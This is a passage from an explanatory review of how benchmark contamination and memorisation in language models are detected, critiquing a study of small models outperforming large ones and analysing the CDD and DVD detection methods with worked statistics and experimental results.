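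The Fisher test can't make up for these weaknesses. An effect size of 0.12 with p = 0.23 suggests a sample of roughly 100 cases, in which a real association of that size would reach the usual 5% significance level only about one time in five. A more basic problem is that the test depends on Hakim's indicators of contamination. If the indicators don't detect memorisation, they should show no association with inverse items whether or not the models had memorised the answers.

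Hakim treats the checks as independent tests that support the same conclusion. Their agreement would be persuasive if they could fail for different reasons. But wordy responses tend to be distinct, to vary in length, and to look like over-reasoning when they are wrong. All three results could therefore follow from many of the models writing at length, which was Hakim's main finding. The checks do make it unlikely that most of the models recite the same short text.

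### What the brevity experiment adds

The brevity experiment is better evidence because it changed the prompt and measured the effect. Asking for brief answers improved the large models enough to cut the small models' lead by two thirds, from 44.2 points to 14.8. There is no obvious reason this would happen if the lead came entirely from memorised answers. The result suggests that the large models could solve many of these items but the standard prompt kept them from doing so. Memorisation would then need to explain only the remaining 14.8 points.

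Other studies support the idea that longer answers can reduce accuracy. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four models seven different token limits on three reasoning benchmarks. After accounting for answers that were cut off, they found that accuracy still fell at some point as the limit rose on 3% to 19% of items. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach a correct answer well before they stop writing. But Hakim's account depends on many large models overthinking the same items, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that the affected items differed greatly from model to model, with an overlap of only 6% to 14%.

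Hakim's own data on length give the account only modest support. Responses to inverse items were significantly longer than responses to other items only on BoolQ (121 tokens against 104, p = 0.022). The difference on MMLU-STEM was larger (81 tokens against 52), but its p-value was 0.056. ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA showed no clear difference. The 95% confidence intervals are inconsistent with these tests. All five are exactly 20 tokens wide, and the interval for MMLU-STEM excludes zero although its p-value is above 0.05.

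Part of the improvement could come from the way Hakim selected the items. Suppose ten small and eleven large models all have a 75% chance of answering an item correctly. By luck alone, the small models would score more than 5 points higher about 45% of the time, and their average lead on those items would be about 17 points. Hakim's inverse items probably include some where the large models did badly on the standard prompt by chance. On those items, their average would rise with almost any new prompt. The prompt that asked for the answer without reasoning also raised the large models' accuracy, to 61.7%.

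Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases in which a smaller model led a larger one by at least five questions in a category. When they asked both models to reason step by step, the median lead fell from eight questions to zero, and the larger model moved ahead in 101 cases. So a lead selected under one prompt can shrink when researchers ask for more reasoning, as well as when they ask for less. The models and tasks differed from Hakim's, and step-by-step reasoning may have had real benefits. Still, Hakim needed a control prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity.

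Selection alone wouldn't explain why the small models' accuracy changed so little. Hakim had selected the items partly because the small models did well on them, so their accuracy should have fallen under a new prompt. Based on the reported figures, it fell only about 3 points, from 84.4% to 81.3%. But the brief prompt shortened the large models' responses by 60% and the small models' by only 15%, so it may have changed the small models' answers less.

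Another possibility is that brief answers were easier to score. The standard multiple-choice prompt didn't ask for a letter, while the brief one did, and the scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, measured this effect in a separate study of forced short answers on the same five benchmarks. On MMLU-STEM, the small model Gemma-4-E4B improved from 36.5% to 71.9% when it had to answer in a telegraphic style. Much of that gain came from the scoring, because the share of responses in which the program could find an answer also rose, from 49% to 88%.

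Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. That rate is good overall, but misreadings could be much more common on the inverse items, because Hakim selected those for apparent failures. If all the misreadings were correct answers by large models to inverse items, they could account for up to 38% of the large models' failures there. The real share must be far lower, but checking the 115 items themselves would have shown what it was.

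The 512-token cap probably matters less. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 92.0% on GSM8K with the same cap, which cut off only 3.0% of its responses. With a cap of 256 tokens, 59.2% were cut off and the score fell to 51.6%. Most of Hakim's large-model responses were well under 512 tokens, though the cap could still have lowered the scores of the wordiest models.

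Adeyemi and colleagues' results on GSM8K, where scoring was more reliable, are compatible with Hakim's. GPT-4o improved from 91.5% to 95.6% under the telegraphic style, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 82.4% to 72.3%. Hakim's larger figure of 26.3 points applies to only 7.7% of the items, and would amount to about 2 points if spread over all of them.

Even if brevity improves large models' accuracy, memorisation could contribute to the improvement. A large model that had memorised the correct letter for a multiple-choice question might give it when asked for a short answer, but reach a different answer when allowed to write at length. This could plausibly happen on MMLU-STEM, one of the two benchmarks on which the large models overtook the small ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a test that hides part of an MMLU question and asks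 the model to supply it. Across six leading models, the test flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions on average, and STEM subjects had the highest rate. However, many of the flags rest on partial matches, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models, produced no exact matches on one version of the test. The high rate is therefore weak evidence that the models had memorised the questions word for word.

### Looking for repetition in the small models

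Hakim acknowledges that the checks "reduce but cannot eliminate concerns" about contamination. Small models could plausibly be more affected than large ones. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures how a model's confidence in a benchmark's texts changes when the prompt includes other examples from the same benchmark. By this measure, Llama-Nemotron-Nano, with 4 billion parameters, was highly contaminated on several benchmarks, while the 253-billion-parameter Ultra model from the same family stayed below 20% on all of them. The method isn't fully reliable, since GPT-OSS-20B, also one of Hakim's 31 models, scored above 99% on every dataset. But the results suggest that the small models need to be examined directly.

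A simple first check for memorisation is to compare the models' answers with the benchmark's own. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, did this after finding that Gemma-2-2B filled gaps in stories and articles better than models more than ten times its size. They collected about 1.28 million responses from 20 models and measured how many words each response shared with the missing text. Only 0.13% exceeded their threshold for a near-copy, and no model exceeded it in more than 0.30% of its responses. This check would catch models that each recited the original text, however different their other answers were, but it would miss a memorised paraphrase.

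Hossain and colleagues also argued that differences between models, including small ones beating large ones, fit real differences in capability better than uniform memorisation. That is true, but it doesn't rule out that some models memorised more than others. The small models' success is also the result that needs explaining, so it can't be evidence for either explanation.

For Hakim's items, the models' responses can be compared with the GSM8K solutions. A fuller test would also sample each small model many times on each inverse item, at a temperature such as 0.8, and measure peakedness and variation in length within that model. It would need control items to show what values to expect without memorisation. The most useful controls would be new questions of the same type and difficulty, written after the models' training. Other items from the same benchmarks that the small models answer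 equally well would also help. If memorisation explains why the small models do unusually well on the inverse items, their sampled responses should be more alike on those items than on others they answer equally well.

Control items would also replace the arbitrary cut-offs. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) calibrates a memorisation test this way, using Wikipedia text from after the models' training cutoff. A tester could similarly flag an inverse item only if its peakedness exceeds that of, say, 95% of the new questions. Some of the Wikipedia controls contained older text that the models could have seen. This raised the threshold and made the test more cautious, so a few contaminated controls would cause missed cases rather than false alarms. To find out how many cases the test misses, the tester could fine-tune some of the small models on a few of the new questions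 and check whether the test flags those questions.

The amount of sampling required would be modest. Fifty samples from each of the 19 small models on all 115 items come to 109,250 responses, and an equal number of control items would double that. Hossain and colleagues collected almost six times as many.

The format of the items is a greater obstacle. Only 13 of the 115 come from GSM8K, and the rest are yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Fu and colleagues warn that a test based on low variation can give false alarms on multiple-choice questions because there are so few possible answers. A model that answers B 50 times may have memorised the letter or may know the answer. Shuffling the options would at least distinguish between the two. When Saxena and colleagues reordered the options in six of their strongest cases, the smaller model kept its lead under every order they tried, so memorised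 letters alone could not have produced it. The model could still have memorised the text of the answers.

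## When does a contaminated model still give varied answers?

Sampling each of Hakim's small models many times would show whether that model recites its answers. But a model can be contaminated without reciting anything, as the crayon example showed, and its answers may then vary as much as a clean model's. Sela measured how often CDD misses contamination for this reason, and how much training makes a model start repeating itself.

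### The design of the experiment

Sela used three models from the Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, which differ only in size. Sela drew 500 problems each from GSM8K and MATH and randomly split each set into 300 for ordinary training, 100 contaminated items and 100 clean items that the model never saw. HumanEval is smaller, so its groups had 100, 32 and 32. Sela then added 0, 1, 5 or 10 copies of the contaminated items to the training problems and fine-tuned each model on the mixture. Most runs made three passes over the data, so the model saw an item three times if it had one copy and thirty times if it had ten.

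Sela tested clean and contaminated items from the same benchmark on the same fine-tuned model, which is the fairer control that DETCON lacked.

Sela also varied how much of the model could change, using either full training or a low-rank adapter like the one in the crayon example. An adapter learns a correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, and the adapter's rank is their narrow dimension. In Pythia-410M, Sela adapted one matrix in each of the 24 layers. Each of these matrices has 1,024 × 3,072 entries, or about 3.1 million. A rank-8 correction to one has only 8 × (1,024 + 3,072) = 32,768 adjustable numbers, or 786,000 across all 24 layers. At rank 256, the total is 25 million. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that an adapter can store only a limited amount of information, and that the limit rises with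 its rank.

### Where CDD starts to work

The table shows detection accuracy for Pythia-410M after three passes. Guessing would give 0.50. For each run, Sela chose the threshold that best separated the two groups, so these figures show CDD at its best.

| Training | Copies | CDD, GSM8K | CDD, HumanEval | CDD, MATH | Perplexity, GSM8K | Perplexity, HumanEval | Perplexity, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
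| Rank 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Rank 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Rank 8 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Rank 256 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Rank 256 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Rank 256 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full | 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
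| Full | 5 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Full | 10 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On GSM8K with ten copies, CDD's accuracy was 0.51 at rank 8, 0.92 at rank 256 and 0.96 with full training. The gap between the two ranks held over nine random splits of the problems, with averages of 0.50 and 0.92. With one copy, which Sela considers the most realistic kind of contamination, CDD was at or near chance in all nine conditions.

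If accuracy above 0.55 counts as better than chance, CDD succeeded in 7 of the 27 conditions and perplexity in 26. Sela chose the best threshold after seeing the results, so even a continuous score that carried no information would average about 0.54 with 100 items in each group and 0.57 with 32. Perplexity's weakest successes, between 0.56 and 0.59, could therefore be luck, but most of its successes are far higher.

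A rank of 8 slowed memorisation but did not prevent it. When Sela trained the same adapter for 20 passes instead of three, CDD's accuracy on GSM8K with ten copies rose from 0.51 to 0.92.

Sela concludes that CDD's performance depends on the absolute number of adjustable parameters, but the results don't fully support this. Full training of Pythia-160M adjusts 162 million parameters, yet CDD stayed at chance on GSM8K even with ten copies. The rank-256 adapter on Pythia-410M adjusts only 25 million, and CDD reached 0.92. The size of the underlying model evidently matters too. On MATH, CDD scored 0.51 after full training of Pythia-410M and 0.83 with the rank-256 adapter. Sela suggests that answer length or regularity may explain why CDD does better on some benchmarks than others, but neither can explain this difference on MATH, because both training methods used the same items.

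### Learning from an item without reciting it

In output collapse, a model gives almost the same response to an item however a tester samples it. Another of Sela's GSM8K examples shows responses without and with collapse. The task is to work out how much Roger still owes on a $100,000 house after he pays 20% down and his parents pay 30% of the remainder. With ten copies and a rank-8 adapter, Pythia-410M produced two different calculations, both wrong. With a rank-256 adapter, its greedy response followed the reference solution to the correct answer, $56,000. Its random sample stated that 20% of 100,000 is 200, subtracted 200 from 100,000 to get 80,000, and still finished with $56,000, because the model had miscopied one number and then continued with the memorised text.

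The rank-8 model had still learned from its training. Its training loss fell from 2.35 to 1.26. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a model has the same loss L on every token of a solution with T tokens, the chance of sampling that solution exactly at temperature 1 is exp(−L × T). GSM8K's solutions average 98 tokens:

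| Loss per token | Probability per token | Chance of sampling a 98-token solution exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 0.28 | about 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | about 5 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

A model can therefore learn a lot before any of 50 samples repeats the solution. The table is only a guide, because near-copies and CDD's lower temperature make repetition somewhat more likely than it shows, and the training loss also covers the other problems. But it explains the pattern Sela found: CDD stayed at chance in runs that ended with a loss between 1 and 3, and its accuracy rose only when the loss was below about 0.5. Many runs with low losses also stayed at chance.

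Sela describes the change as abrupt, with no intermediate zone, but some results lie in between, such as the accuracy of 0.59 for rank 256 with five copies. If CDD flagged no clean items in that run, it caught 18 of the 100 contaminated ones. Each item may change abruptly but cross the threshold at a different time. Even in the fully trained model, where CDD's accuracy was 0.96, the average peakedness of contaminated items was only 0.34. CDD worked because clean items stayed at zero, so a few near-copies were enough to make a contaminated item stand out.

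A negative CDD result is almost no evidence about whether a model ever saw an item if the exposure was light. It is stronger evidence that recitation doesn't explain a high score, which is the question with Hakim's small models, because a model that can't reproduce an answer can't raise its score by reciting it. The exception is a model that recites under greedy decoding, which Hakim used to score the models, but not under sampling.

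### Recitation that breaks down under sampling

Schaeffer and colleagues found contaminated models that still gave varied answers in experiments with repeated copies of MATH. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. At temperature 1, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. The drop was larger for longer solutions. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

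Their explanation is that a recitation has to survive every token. For most of their models, the loss at the t-th token of a solution followed the formula

L(t) ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

Here E is the uncertainty that never goes away, A is the extra uncertainty at the start, and α is how quickly that extra uncertainty fades as the recitation proceeds. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reciting all T tokens:

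P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

The table uses invented values for three models that are equally likely to recite a 100-token solution.

| Model | P(100) | P(400) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant uncertainty (E = 0.018, A = 0) | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| Uncertainty fades slowly (E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Uncertainty fades quickly (E = 0, A = 1, α = 1.5) | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Only the last model can recite text of any length, because its confidence grows faster than its errors accumulate. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that temperature divides α, so a higher temperature can turn a stable recitation into a fragile one. CDD samples at a temperature of 0.8, which is above the range in which Schaeffer and colleagues' scores were stable. A contaminated model could therefore recite the right answer when a benchmark uses greedy decoding, yet give varied answers when CDD samples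 it. Leaked test items that have been reworded may add to the variety, since *DVD* (2026) reports that models trained on them alternate between recall and freer sampling.

### Changing CDD's settings

Sela tried the obvious remedy of lowering the temperature, and also varied other settings. The tests on GSM8K with ten copies used temperatures from 0.4 to 1.2, edit-distance limits (α) from 0.01 to 0.20, and 10 to 100 samples. For Pythia-410M with a rank-8 adapter, accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 at all 14 values tested. The highest accuracy in any condition where CDD had failed was 0.59, for the fully trained 70-million-parameter model at temperature 0.4.

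The settings mattered more where CDD already worked. For the fully trained Pythia-410M, allowing more edits raised accuracy from 0.96 to 0.98, and a temperature of 1.2 lowered it to 0.72. Doubling the samples to 100 raised accuracy by only 0.01. More samples help when near-copies are rare, but not when their probability is almost zero. A very low temperature has the opposite problem to a high one, because it makes a model repeat itself on clean items too. At temperature 0, every sample would match the greedy response and peakedness would be 1 for every item.

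### Do larger models collapse sooner?

Sela warns against applying the small-model results to models of about 7 billion parameters, the size on which Dong and colleagues validated CDD. Larger models memorise more readily, so their answers should lose their variety after fewer copies of the test data. Experiments on larger models support this, but also suggest that light exposure remains hard to detect.

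Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, put medical records into the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. They then gave the model the beginning of a record and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The table shows how often it did:

| Adapter rank | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
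|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of the record | 0% | 0.3% | 21% | 37% | 49% | 50% |
| One copy of the record | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

With ten copies, recall rose steeply between ranks 16 and 64, much as CDD's accuracy did between ranks 8 and 256 in Sela's runs, but with one copy recall stayed below 1% at every rank. If the rank-16 adapter covered every weight matrix, it had about 24 million adjustable parameters, almost as many as Sela's rank-256 adapter, yet it produced hardly any recall. The number of adjustable parameters is therefore a poor guide to when collapse will occur in a different model trained on different data. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) also found little close copying in Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters after adapter training on text without duplicates.

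Contamination can raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score while many of its correct answers still vary. In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval for 20 passes and applied TED, a correction that removes every sample within two edits of the greedy response. The model's sampled answers scored 32.9% before contamination and averaged 47.4% over the first third of the training. With TED, these scores were 30.6% and 39.7%, so about 9 points of the 14.5-point gain remained. CDD might still have flagged many of these items because its default threshold is low.

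Heavy contamination, by contrast, turned almost all the correct answers into versions of one response. After similar training on GSM8K, the model's average score over the last third was 99.5%, and TED reduced it to 5.0%. Hou and colleagues used a much looser limit of 50 edits there, but the same limit had lowered the clean model's score by only 1.5 points.

These experiments all add test items or records during fine-tuning, where they make up a far larger share of the training data than in pretraining. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters whose pretraining data are known. One method gave a model 50 tokens of a text and measured how much of the next 50 it reproduced. It distinguished datasets the model had seen from later ones with an average AUC of 0.73, but only 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Two other methods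 based on generated text averaged 0.56 and 0.67. Lau and colleagues attribute these results to the methods' reliance on near-exact reproduction, which is unlikely for text a model may have seen only once. They did not test CDD, but it may have the same weakness because it relies on a similar kind of repetition. Mathis's negative result on pretraining data supports this.

Detectors that use token probabilities aren't always reliable on larger models either. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such detectors on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors, including CDD, also performed close to chance on reasoning models trained on benchmark questions with worked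 reasoning.

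## Can memorisation make answers more variable in wording or length?

*DVD* proposes a method of the same name (Detection via Variance of generation Distribution) that treats a certain kind of variation in answers as evidence of memorisation. The method is designed to detect variant contamination, where a model has been trained on reworded benchmark items. The idea is that such a model sometimes follows a solution it remembers and sometimes works the problem out afresh, so its samples should vary more than those of a clean model, which always works the problem out. CDD looks for the opposite pattern, in which samples cluster around the greedy response.

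Memorisation can make answers less diverse in wording and more variable in length at the same time. Suppose 25 of 50 samples reproduce one memorised solution and the other 25 all differ. If greedy decoding also gives the memorised solution, peakedness is 0.5 and CDD flags the item. Only 26 of the 50 responses are distinct, so by that count the wording is less diverse than a clean model's. But the samples come from two different processes, which can increase the spread of other quantities, such as token probabilities and length.

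### How DVD measures variation

The tester samples 50 responses to an item. In each response, DVD finds the 20 tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, and divides by the response's length in tokens, T:

D = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₂₀) / T

The DVD score is the variance of D across the 50 responses, and a high score counts as a sign of contamination. Unlike CDD, DVD needs token probabilities as well as text.

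For example, a recited solution of 60 tokens whose 20 least likely tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a D of 20 × ln 0.9 / 60 = −0.035. A fresh derivation of 200 tokens whose 20 least likely tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a D of −0.23. The variance of D is 0.0095 if half the samples are of each kind, and 0 if all of them are derivations with the same D.

In general, if a model recalls a solution in a share r of its samples, the variance is

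Var(D) = r × s_M² + (1 − r) × s_U² + r(1 − r)(μ_M − μ_U)²

Here μ_M and s_M² are the mean and variance of D when the model recalls a solution, and μ_U and s_U² are the same quantities when it does not. The last term is the extra variance from switching between these two cases. It is largest when r is one half and zero when the model always or never recalls.

*DVD* argues from this formula that contamination raises the variance, but that is true only under a condition. Recalled responses probably vary less than fresh ones, which lowers the rest of the sum. The total exceeds the clean model's variance, s_U², only if

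(1 − r)(μ_M − μ_U)² > s_U² − s_M²

If recalled responses don't vary at all and make up 90% of samples, the total variance exceeds that of clean responses only when the recalled and clean means are more than 3.2 clean-response standard deviations apart. A strongly memorised item can therefore have a lower DVD score than a clean one, so DVD may fail on the items that CDD detects most easily.

Dividing by length also makes the score vary with response length, even when the token probabilities don't change. Suppose a clean model's 20 least likely tokens always have probabilities of 0.1, but half its derivations take 100 tokens and half take 200. The variance of the score is then 0.013, higher than in the contaminated example. The paper acknowledges that the score is sensitive to response length and stopping rules, and recommends calibrating it separately for each type of task.

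### Tests on reworded problems

The researchers tested DVD on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. GPT-4o wrote variants of the questions by changing the names and objects, the setting, the numbers or the order of the narrative, and discarded those it judged faulty. The researchers fine-tuned models on these variants and tested whether each detector could identify the original questions. They trained either all the parameters for one pass or a rank-8 adapter for ten passes. The table gives the range of AUCs across four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Min-K%++ averages adjusted log-probabilities for the least likely tokens of the published answer.

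| Training and benchmark | DVD | CDD | Min-K%++ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, Omni-MATH | 0.67–0.75 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Full, SuperGPQA | 0.71–0.77 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.51–0.52 |
| Adapter, Omni-MATH | 0.72–0.77 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Adapter, SuperGPQA | 0.67–0.75 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.36–0.46 | 0.37–0.50 |

DVD had the highest AUC of eight detectors in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, benchmark and training. The exception was the fully trained 32-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH, where Min-K%++ reached 0.681 and DVD 0.667. DVD was also the best or nearly the best detector on Llama 3.1 8B. Still, an AUC of 0.75 is moderate. If the scores of clean and contaminated items had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean items would catch about a quarter of the contaminated ones.

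CDD did much worse here than in Dong and colleagues' tests on rewritten solutions, where the problem stayed the same. Some of the new variants change the problem. One original asks for the largest possible value of one of five numbers that sum to 8 and whose squares sum to 16, which is 16/5. In the variant, the totals are 10 and 20, and the answer is 2. A model that recited the variant's solution would get the original wrong. To benefit, it has to recall the method and apply it to new numbers, which is close to ordinary practice and leaves little repeated text for CDD to detect.

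Other results cast doubt on the comparison between contaminated and clean questions. A detector that used the model's average loss on the published answer had AUCs of 0.33 to 0.41 on SuperGPQA, so answers to contaminated questions tended to have higher loss than answers to clean ones. Training on variants is unlikely to cause this by itself. The two groups of questions may have differed from the start, for example in difficulty or answer length, and DVD may partly be detecting that difference. Running DVD on the models before fine-tuning would test this, because its AUC should then be 0.5 if the groups are comparable. This check is especially important because DVD's AUC was already high early in training.

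The paper's more direct evidence for switching comes from repeated sampling on 100 questions. As the theory predicts, the summed log-probabilities of the least likely tokens formed two peaks for contaminated questions and one for clean questions. However, if the plots pool responses to different questions, two peaks could also mean that the model had memorised some questions and not others, without switching on any single question. The paper also attributes one of DVD's successes to memorisation keeping D "low and stable" across samples, but stable values would give a low score.

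A single response can mix recall with fresh reasoning, so dividing responses into two states is a simplification. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, studied how familiar phrases affect individual tokens within a worked solution. For each token, they compared the model's probabilities for 20 candidates with how often each candidate followed the same words in the training data. Familiar phrases were the main influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens, though these were common phrases rather than leaked answers.

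### How often will a contaminated model recite?

The effect of switching depends on r, the share of samples in which the model recites. The most detailed evidence on what determines r comes from Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with repeated copies of the MATH test set, whose 5,000 problems and solutions come to about 1.4 million tokens. They pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web pages mixed with copies of the test set. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, so each copy replaced some web text, and the same number of copies made up a larger share of a smaller model's training data. For example, 100 copies made up 2% of the data for the largest model and 21% for the smallest.

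Although it took around 100 copies to raise scores sharply, far fewer affected the models' loss on the test solutions. The researchers fitted the formula

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−a)

where C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, C₀ and a are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. E was 3.594 without contamination and 0.035 with 316 copies. These losses correspond to average probabilities per token of about 3% and 97%. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a loss below 3.594, which the formula implies no uncontaminated model could reach at any size. That conclusion extrapolates a long way from five small models. Even so, a single copy can evidently leave a trace in the token probabilities without raising the score.

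The higher scores came from recitation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04% at every level of contamination they reported, up to 316 copies. This result conflicts with DVD's premise that training on one version of a problem changes how a model answers another. However, DVD's models were much larger and had already learned enough mathematics to adapt a remembered solution.

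Later training weakened the recitations. Schaeffer and colleagues extended pretraining with new web pages, to as much as 16 times the original amount of text. This lowered the loss on MATH for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the smallest model and at only one copy for the model with 93 million parameters.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similar effect. It reduced the loss on the test set for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of it, made no difference at ten, and increased the loss above ten. On problems with changed numbers, it reduced the loss in 14 of 17 conditions, so the models were gaining skill while forgetting the test solutions. Developers usually train a released model well beyond the minimum and then fine-tune it, so it may only partly remember a leaked item. That would produce a mixture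 of recited and fresh answers.

The tester's settings also change the share. As the previous section described, recitation becomes less reliable with longer solutions and higher temperatures. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 1% chance of leaving a memorised text at each token, and that each token has only one alternative. Changing the temperature to t raises the odds of leaving to the power 1/t. The chance of reciting the whole solution is then:

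| Temperature | 100-token solution | 400-token solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 2% |

A model's answers could therefore be nearly uniform for one memorised item and almost all different for another. Such differences could be large in MATH, where solutions range from 15 to 1,949 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that testers could check for contamination by raising the temperature and looking for an unusually steep drop in the score. In their experiments, contaminated scores collapsed because the models had little ability to solve a problem once they had left the memorised solution. A more capable model might still reach the right answer, and its score would then fall much less. The study tested only small models on one benchmark, so the number of copies and the temperature at which recitation breaks down could be quite different for larger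 models or other benchmarks.

### Short recitations mixed with long derivations

The mixture argument also applies to length. If a model recites a 60-token solution in half its samples and derives the answer in 200 tokens in the other half, the mean length is 130 tokens, the standard deviation is 70, and the CV is 0.54. This is well above Hakim's cut-offs of 0.15 for memorisation and 0.30 for natural variation, so the item would not be flagged as memorised.

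A fresh derivation also varies in length from sample to sample. The table assumes that derivations have a standard deviation of 30 tokens and that recitations are always 60 tokens long:

| Share of samples recited | Mean length | CV |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 186 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 130 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 74 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 61 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 |

The coefficient of variation (CV) of answer length falls below its clean value only when the model recites in more than 99.5% of samples. A single 200-token derivation among 49 recitations gives a CV of 0.31.

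Whether recitation raises or lowers the CV depends on how long the memorised solution is. If it also had 200 tokens, the CV would fall steadily as recitation became more common, reaching 0.11 when half the samples were recited. A plot of the lengths would therefore be more informative than the CV, because many responses of exactly the same length would stand out however much the other lengths varied. The tester could then read those responses to see whether their text is the same.

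### How much do lengths vary without memorisation?

A useful cut-off would need to reflect how much response lengths normally vary. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports this variation for the reasoning models Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, in a study of training methods. For each question, the researchers measured how far the lengths of correct responses were from their mean, on average, as a percentage of that mean. If the lengths follow a bell curve, the CV is about 1.25 times this figure. The table gives CVs estimated this way after standard reinforcement learning, for questions that the original model solved more than 75% of the time. AIME 2026 is a mathematics competition held after Qwen3's release.

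| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On these figures, a cut-off of 0.15 falls within the normal range and would flag many questions for which a capable model simply writes solutions of similar length. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a method that rewards suitable response lengths, the estimated CV on the same group of AIME 2026 questions fell to 0.12, even though Qwen3's original training could not have included those questions.

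MATH-500 is much older, and Wu and colleagues found that an earlier Qwen model could complete many of its questions from memory. Yet its CVs are only slightly lower than those for AIME 2026, and easier questions could explain the difference. The figures are averages over many questions, so they could hide a few memorised ones. They also exclude wrong answers, which matters because *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that length and correctness were strongly correlated among samples of the same question. A model's answers to a question may therefore vary more in length simply because some of them are wrong.

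Some reasoning models also switch between short and long answers without having memorised anything. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs may solve a problem efficiently in one sample and struggle at length in another. For QwQ and Qwen3, length varies less between samples. The evidence is indirect, because the study measured how much redundancy varied across at most three correct answers per problem. But it suggests that a model's answers can fall into a short group and a long group because of luck in finding a good approach.

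Problem difficulty and fine-tuning can also affect average length. In *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote more on harder problems. Fine-tuning can weaken this relationship. *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street-level views, reports that Gemini 3 Pro wrote more as the examples became harder, while fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote short responses of nearly constant length at every difficulty level. Their accuracy had improved, so the constant length was not a sign that they had stopped working.

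A model's typical answer length can come from the style of its training examples, even if none of the test items were among them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used synthetic grade-school problems to compare models trained on solutions containing only the necessary steps with models trained on solutions that worked out every quantity in the problem. On problems needing 15 operations, 99.9% of solutions from the models trained on minimal solutions were themselves minimal, against 40% from the others. Replacing a tenth of the longer training solutions with minimal ones raised the 40% to about three quarters.

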